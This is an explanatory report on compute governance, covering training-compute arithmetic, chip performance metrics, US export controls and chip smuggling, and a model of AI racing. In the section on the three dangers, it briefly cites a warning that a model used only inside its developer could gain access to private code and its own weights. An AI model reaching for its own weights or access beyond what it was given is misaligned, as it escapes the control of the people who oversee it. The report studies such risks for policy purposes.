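# How much compute governance helps against AI misuse, racing and uncontrolled training runs

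## Why computing power can be governed, and the three dangers it is meant to reduce

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge about it, to influence who develops and uses artificial intelligence (AI), and how. "Compute" refers to both computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and American and European rules have imposed duties on developers of models whose training exceeds a set number of operations. Researchers and officials have also proposed identity checks on customers who rent chips from cloud companies, functions inside chips that report or limit their use, and international limits on the size of training runs.

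Supporters hope that such measures will reduce three dangers: malicious use of AI, a race in which rivals neglect safety, and uncontrolled training runs. These dangers involve different actors and different numbers of chips, so a measure that works against one may do little about another.

### Training, inference and the size of a run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the network predicts its data well. A language model's data consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference each time someone uses it.

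The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule leaves out later stages of training, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only the active ones.

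By 2026 a run of that size was no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimated that the largest known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fourteen times as much. It also found that the training compute of leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

Inference needs only the forward pass, or about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the example model takes around 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so it would take 45 billion such answers to match the training run. Popular services reach such volumes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments. The final training run, the part lawmakers usually count, uses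 a minority of a laboratory's compute.

### How American rules measure a chip

FLOP measure a job. To rank the chips that do the job, American export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

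MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a score of 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score is used.

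Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022 that is now the usual point of comparison, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 16,000.

TPP has known flaws. Nvidia's newer GB300 runs at 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. At 8 bits, it is only about two and a half times as fast as the H100, and in late 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading developer that had used the extra 4-bit speed in training. TPP also leaves out memory, so it is a better guide to what a chip can train than to how well it can serve users. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Nvidia says it can run language models up to twice as fast.

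### Four properties of compute

The standard case for governing AI through its chips comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from an unusually concentrated supply chain. They rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

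| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and newer evidence supports some better than others.

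Large training runs are detectable because they need so much hardware. A single H100 at its 8-bit peak would need about 580 years for the example run above. Twenty thousand of them, at a third of peak speed, would need about a month and draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Such a load requires a large building, a grid connection and permits, and outsiders do find these sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permit records, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. The sites it tracks include a Huawei facility in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates at 170 megawatts, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

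The method is rough because analysts infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. TechSpot reported that their estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. Sastry and colleagues add that a developer could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Modest sites also become less conspicuous as the industry grows. A 25-megawatt site would use little over 1% of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

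Locating a data center also doesn't show what it is being used for. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than twenty training runs a month on the scale of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Satellites can't distinguish these runs from one another or from inference. The data center's operator has somewhat better clues. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, point out that inference requires constant internet traffic with customers, while training mostly reads data stored on site.

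Excludability is the firmest of the four properties. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Information has neither feature, since anyone who downloads a published method or a set of model weights can copy it at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Ownership of chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use, so even these leading developers depend on suppliers who could cut them off.

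Hardware is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and read their specifications, which is simpler than measuring a research team's talent. But officials want to measure danger, and compute is only a proxy for it. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level after a training run of less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-4's. A hundred H100s could do that much computation in under three weeks. A specialised model with dangerous abilities could need just as little compute, and controls strict enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless models.

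The concentrated supply chain makes control at the source practical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. China is working to escape this dependence, so far slowly. The Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls, expected Chinese output of AI chips in 2026 to reach 1–2% of American production. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's overall lead in compute will fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold, which is still very large.

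Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but think such rules inadequate for the worst risks. A copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators cannot hope to find every copy, especially stolen ones. Some harms, such as those from a newly designed pathogen, also spread far beyond the place where the model was run. Regulating chips would let governments act earlier, during training, which needs many chips and is done by few organisations.

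One reason for caution about this case is that several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call suspicion on those grounds healthy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that policies built on these properties tend to assume the necessary technology works without demonstrating it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the political objection that a resource that is easy to meter and withhold suits any state or company that wants control, whatever its purpose. This objection bears more on whether compute governance is desirable than on whether it works, but governments are less likely to cooperate if they distrust whoever controls access to compute.

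### The three dangers

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause serious harm, for example through a biological or cyber attack. The typical actor is small and has little money, though some are well-funded states. Misuse takes little compute, because the actor doesn't have to train a large model. It can steal one, use a commercial service, or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Compute governance succeeds against misuse if it denies the dangerous capability to those who would abuse it, or delays them long enough for others to prepare defences. Most successes will be delays, because an attacker needs only a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed to reach any given level keeps falling.

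Racing is competition in which developers or states cut safety work for fear of falling behind. The competitors are rich and well known. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Because racing depends on relative position, cheaper methods that reach everyone at once need not change the order. Compute governance succeeds here if the rivals slow down, or if they come to trust each other enough that none feels compelled to cut corners. That trust depends on evidence each side can check for itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests satellite images as one such check in future agreements. A measure that only widens the leader's lead does not count as success unless the leader uses some of that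 lead for safety work.

An uncontrolled training run is one that may produce a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. The danger may begin before the model is released. Sastry and colleagues warn that a model used only inside its developer's company could gain access to private code and even to its own weights. Such a run needs as much compute as the largest runs of the day, at least until better methods let smaller runs produce the same abilities. If the developer is a known laboratory, the location of the chips is known, and the difficulty is in judging the run and having the authority to halt it. A project hidden from the authorities must first be found. The five largest American developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide, so monitoring only those five would leave most of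 the world's AI chips unwatched. In both cases, success means detecting the run and stopping it in time, because leaked weights cannot be recovered.

One of these dangers can lead to another. A state that fears losing a race has a motive to train a model in secret, and a criminal could then steal the model and misuse it.

### Denying, revealing and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Allocation includes giving chips to favoured users, such as universities, but withholding chips is what matters against these three dangers. A compute governance measure can therefore deny chips to an actor, reveal what an actor does with them, or enforce conditions on their use.

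Denial, of which export controls are the main example, relies on excludability and the concentrated supply chain. A government can block chip sales without knowing what the buyer would do with the chips. This makes denial comparatively simple to run but also blunt, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory lose access to the same hardware. Denial hurts only those who need more chips than they can get some other way, which is true far more often of a well-funded laboratory than of a small group with a downloaded model.

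Revealing how computing power is used relies on being able to detect and quantify it. Examples include reporting duties, satellite monitoring and know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to find out who their clients are. Information alone doesn't stop a reckless training run, so a report is useful only if whoever receives it has the power to act. Between rivals, information can do more, because each side may be willing to hold back if it knows the other is doing so.

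Enforcement is the most demanding, since it takes both knowledge of what the chips are doing and the means to interfere. Examples include a licence that requires safety tests before a large run, and an international cap if its members can check and punish violations. Sastry and colleagues discuss a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would have to activate together before a risky run could begin, though nobody has built one for AI. Cloud companies already have a simpler option, which is to shut off a customer's machines the same day they learn the customer is breaking the rules.

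## Chip export controls: how they work and how much leaks through

The United States controls AI chip exports mostly through licensing, and officials block a sale only by refusing a licence. Before shipping, an exporter has to establish what the chip can do, where it is going and who ultimately owns the buyer. These facts determine whether the exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department and how likely it is to get one.

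### From chip to licence

An exporter first checks how the chip is classified. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security classifies advanced AI chips under the code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Since October 2023, a data-center chip has fallen into the stricter part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. An H100 scores about 16,000. A second test covers chips with lower scores that pack a lot of processing power into a small area of silicon, because buyers could otherwise compensate by using more of them.

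In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) required licences to export controlled chips to three groups of countries, except for members that also belong to a group of close partners. One of the three, Country Group D:5, contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A sale also needs a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia.

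The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then review the application, starting from a presumption set by the rules. Under the 2023 rule, most applications for D:5 countries, Macau and companies headquartered there faced a presumption of denial, while applications for the other listed countries had a presumption of approval.

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so these steps would reach few of them if they applied only to goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American jurisdiction to certain items that foreign companies make with American technology or software, or in plants whose major equipment derives from it. For example, a law firm's review, Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), describes a penalty of about $36 million against the German company Bosch. Two of its subsidiaries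 had produced sensors and automotive software in Germany, in plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology, knowing that Huawei or its affiliates would use them.

The Entity List restricts sales to named companies, whatever the chip's performance. Sales to a listed company need a licence even for American goods that its competitors can buy freely. Many listed companies still get licences. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported in 2021 that the Commerce Department had approved 301 licences in about six months, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Subsidiaries are another weak point, because the list has traditionally covered only the companies it names. In September 2025 the Bureau extended it to any firm that listed companies own by half or more, then suspended the change within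 two months during trade talks with China. As of mid-2026, the extension was due to take effect that November unless the talks brought another delay.

### From near-ban to case-by-case sales

The Bureau introduced the chip controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation, including its use of AI in weapons design and surveillance. The first version covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and needed no licence. The October 2023 rule dropped link speed from the test, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department required licences for them in April 2025.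 The US government lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered chips and some model weights, and sorted countries into three tiers, from close allies that needed no licence to countries such as China, which faced a presumption of denial. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. As Miller Chevalier notes, the Bureau had still not removed the text from the regulations by mid-2026, though it wasn't enforcing it.

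The next large change loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved exports of such chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP doesn't measure memory.

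Exports must meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. These sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, in the United States before export. The recipient must check its customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

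The conditions on supply are stricter than those on use. The 50% cap grows with American sales and applies to each product separately, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on China's compute. Laboratory tests confirm a chip's capabilities, which were seldom in doubt, but the Chinese data center that bought the chips is responsible for keeping out unauthorised users.

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department used its new discretion to approve 879,000, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to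 the Chinese military, account for 31% of the approved chips. The Commerce Department replied that its licensing followed the January rule and its added security requirements.

Few of these chips reached China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped as of May. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if all the approved chips had shipped, they would have supplied roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

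### What prosecutors and investigators have found

Export rules govern the sale of chips but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, provide no way to detect later diversion through third countries. In the cases *5G CATS* (2026) describes, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

By December 2026 the Justice Department had brought roughly six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. Some of the largest figures come from this group and from a prosecution in Taiwan:

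| Case | Alleged value | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, sold to a company in Thailand | $2.5 billion, with $510 million explicitly traced to China | Employees charged in 2026 |
| Servers from a California business, routed through Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Chips from a smuggling ring in Texas | $160 million | Ring broken up in 2025 |
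| 74 servers from Taiwan | About $40 million | Several people charged in August 2026 |

Many of these allegations have not been tested in court, but they show how much basic checks can miss. The Thai company didn't have the roughly 100 megawatts of data-center space needed to run the servers it had ordered. Officials think Nvidia should have noticed, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify their use and accept inspections, but that the checking often falls to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an interest in the sale.

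The best-known investigation, into the Singapore-based data-center company Megaspeed, has produced no charges so far. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit trade. News reports cited by Epoch AI put the imports at 136,000 processors or more, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it. Singapore questioned a senior executive in 2025 but couldn't find enough evidence for charges. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026.

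Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, maintains that the company obeyed the law and never sold to a customer it expected to divert chips. On 1 December he admitted under oath that some chips had ended up in China anyway, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Export controls are hard to enforce partly because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so American investigators have to stop them before they arrive. Until recently, a buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand with no parent in an embargoed country could usually import them without a licence. A November 2026 rule, mainly about remote access to chips in foreign data centers, added licence requirements for those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil. The enforcement budget is also growing. Congress gave the Bureau $44 million more for enforcement in fiscal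 2026, and the agency has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its small enforcement team.

### How many chips get through

Court cases can't give a total, because they include only the smugglers who were noticed. Epoch AI therefore estimated the trade from both ends, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Leaving aside the simulations it used to handle uncertainty, the two calculations are:

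smuggled chips ≈ credible reports of diverted chips ÷ share of smuggling detected

smuggled chips ≈ number of sellers in China × chips per seller ÷ share of trade that goes through sellers

For its first calculation, Epoch AI gathered allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some claims might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then assumed that journalists and authorities had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second calculation used reports of dozens of sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and assumed that these sellers handled 82% of the trade. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

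Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute, and the top of the range more than half. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, so each detected chip could represent anywhere from ten smuggled chips to little more than one. Epoch AI based its assumption of 25% partly on research on tax evasion, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

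Other estimates are similar but provide less support than they seem to, because they aren't independent and the underlying market data are thin. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000, but it took much of its seller calculation from the CNAS model. A later estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, of 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, also started from that model. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

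Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but a flow of that size through one country would be consistent with a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands.

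Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Large cases attract more attention, so the two companies' true share is probably lower. But if it is close to that high, checking a few dozen big buyers more closely would stop far more compute than hunting for small dealers.

Leakage on this scale weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless. If smuggled chips were a third of China's total, it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone had.

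### Controls on the machines that make chips

Smuggling and licensed sales would matter less if China could make enough advanced chips of its own. The United States and its allies have tried to prevent this by restricting exports of chipmaking machines.

The most important chipmaking tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength can print very fine patterns. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the ban to the best of the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The United States imposed its own equipment controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

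China can still make AI chips with DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and can add defects. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* say only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the normal 80%. SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects the limits on lithography to hold SMIC back until at least the end of the decade.

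Memory is the tighter constraint for now. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, or it sits idle waiting for data. CXMT, the leading Chinese producer, has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, but it too cannot buy EUV machines, as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's expected output for 2026, only 240,000 of 1.5 million AI chips would have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 would use a slower kind. Altogether, the chips would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's output. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028.

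Controls on chipmaking equipment also leak. Chinese factories bought heavily before new restrictions arrived, and they have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice the total of late 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. The controls also create customers for Chinese toolmakers, whose share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. These toolmakers don't yet have a substitute for EUV machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect one before 2030.

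A bill called the MATCH Act would restrict most of the remaining DUV sales and press allies to adopt the same rules, with unilateral American enforcement if they refuse. The Dutch government has rejected it as a breach of sovereignty. A ban on new sales might have little effect for some time, because CXMT and another memory maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Withholding maintenance would give the allies more power over existing factories, whose yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines, but Congress has softened it to require American permission instead.

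### The bills in the defense package

By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The three are the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, the last of which concerns location checks on exported chips. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for the past half century.

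The AI Overwatch Act would move some control over licensing from the president to Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version by 42 votes to 2 in January, over the opposition of the White House's AI adviser. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) described a bill with two thresholds for chip power. Exporting chips above the lower threshold would require a licence, and exporting chips above the higher one to countries of concern would be illegal. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

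Accounts of the ban's length differ. Eastland reports that it would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, from China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would permanently ban the most advanced chips. President Trump already opposes Blackwell sales to China, so the ban's immediate effect would be to make it harder for him or a successor to lift the restriction as part of a deal. License applications for H200s would still be decided case by case unless the final text extends the ban to less advanced chips.

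### Who loses access

Export controls limit the scale of a large state-backed programme. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough of them for one laboratory to match its American rivals. The think tank judged that China could do this when the leading American training clusters had about 100,000 chips. If current trends continue, a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030, far more than the smuggling documented so far would supply. The controls therefore affect a Chinese competitor more as training runs grow.

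Export controls do not limit uncontrolled training runs by American laboratories. They can make a secret Chinese project smaller, but smuggled chips don't appear in the sales records that might have helped reveal it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, although it found no lasting drop in the share of Chinese computing power that its database covered.

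Export controls barely hinder a small group bent on misuse, because a few dozen chips may be enough. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is tiny compared with estimates of total smuggling, but it is about as much hardware as such a group would need. A group in Texas or Paris could ordinarily buy the same chips without anyone having to apply for a licence.

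## Whether export controls slow or sharpen the race

Supporters of export controls argue that a country can use a technological lead to make AI safer. If American laboratories are far enough ahead of Chinese ones, they can hold a model back for testing, or stop to fix a problem, and still finish first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. Supporters therefore see export controls as a way to stay ahead without rushing development.

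For export controls to work, a chip shortage has to slow Chinese developers, American developers have to use the extra time for safety, and China's response must not make the race more dangerous.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the idea into a simple model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

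Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, its safety level can reach 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If export controls double the lead to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5 and cut the risk to 50%. If it keeps its safety at 0.25 instead, it wins by more, but the risk stays at 75%. If the controls also anger the rival enough to raise enmity to 1, a leader that uses its whole lead for safety can reach only 0.4, and the risk is 60%. In this model, a control reduces the danger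 only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

In Armstrong's model, risk also rises with the number of teams and with what they know. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face an average risk of 67%, and five such teams face 83%. For two teams that know nobody's capabilities, including their own, the risk is 50%. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to advance, while Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once. Restraint is easier to sustain over time if each side can see that the other is keeping to it.

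### How far the chip gap holds China back

Nobody knows China's total compute with any precision. The smuggling estimates imply about 2 million H100-equivalents inside the country at the end of 2025, or roughly an eighth of the world total. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every known source, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article reached the same figure by estimating that China's AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and dividing by 20%, the assumed share of all chips at work at any moment. The match provides limited reassurance, because the article's range for that share, 10–30%, gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. By October, the Institute for Progress put the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million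 in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

Individual Chinese developers are much further behind than these totals suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting rented chips.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger's capacity to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028, but it also found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have about 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028. Horinger uses only Huawei's chips, so it is a better guide to what China can build without Nvidia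 than to the best cluster a Chinese laboratory can rent or assemble.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disputes how much the chip gap matters. On a podcast in April, he argued that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and could link four or ten times as many together because its energy is practically free. China does have power and buildings to spare. It has 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity in operation and about 50 more under construction or announced, compared with 56 in operation in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that "mainstream" chips include those in cars and washing machines, which can't train an AI model. China makes few of the chips that can, which limits how many it could link together.

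Chinese models trail American ones by less than the hardware gap might suggest. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap may have widened since then, and in November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said it could reach nine months. The best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index of general ability, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), however, rated China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, though it rated the G7 side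 dominant in semiconductors.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the Institute for Progress's explanation for the short lag. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a case of distillation in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

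A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months to the lag. As a rough estimate, if smuggled chips supply a third of China's compute, stopping all smuggling would lengthen the lag by about two months, though China would recover some of that through distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the value of compute higher, equating a tenfold advantage with one to two years.

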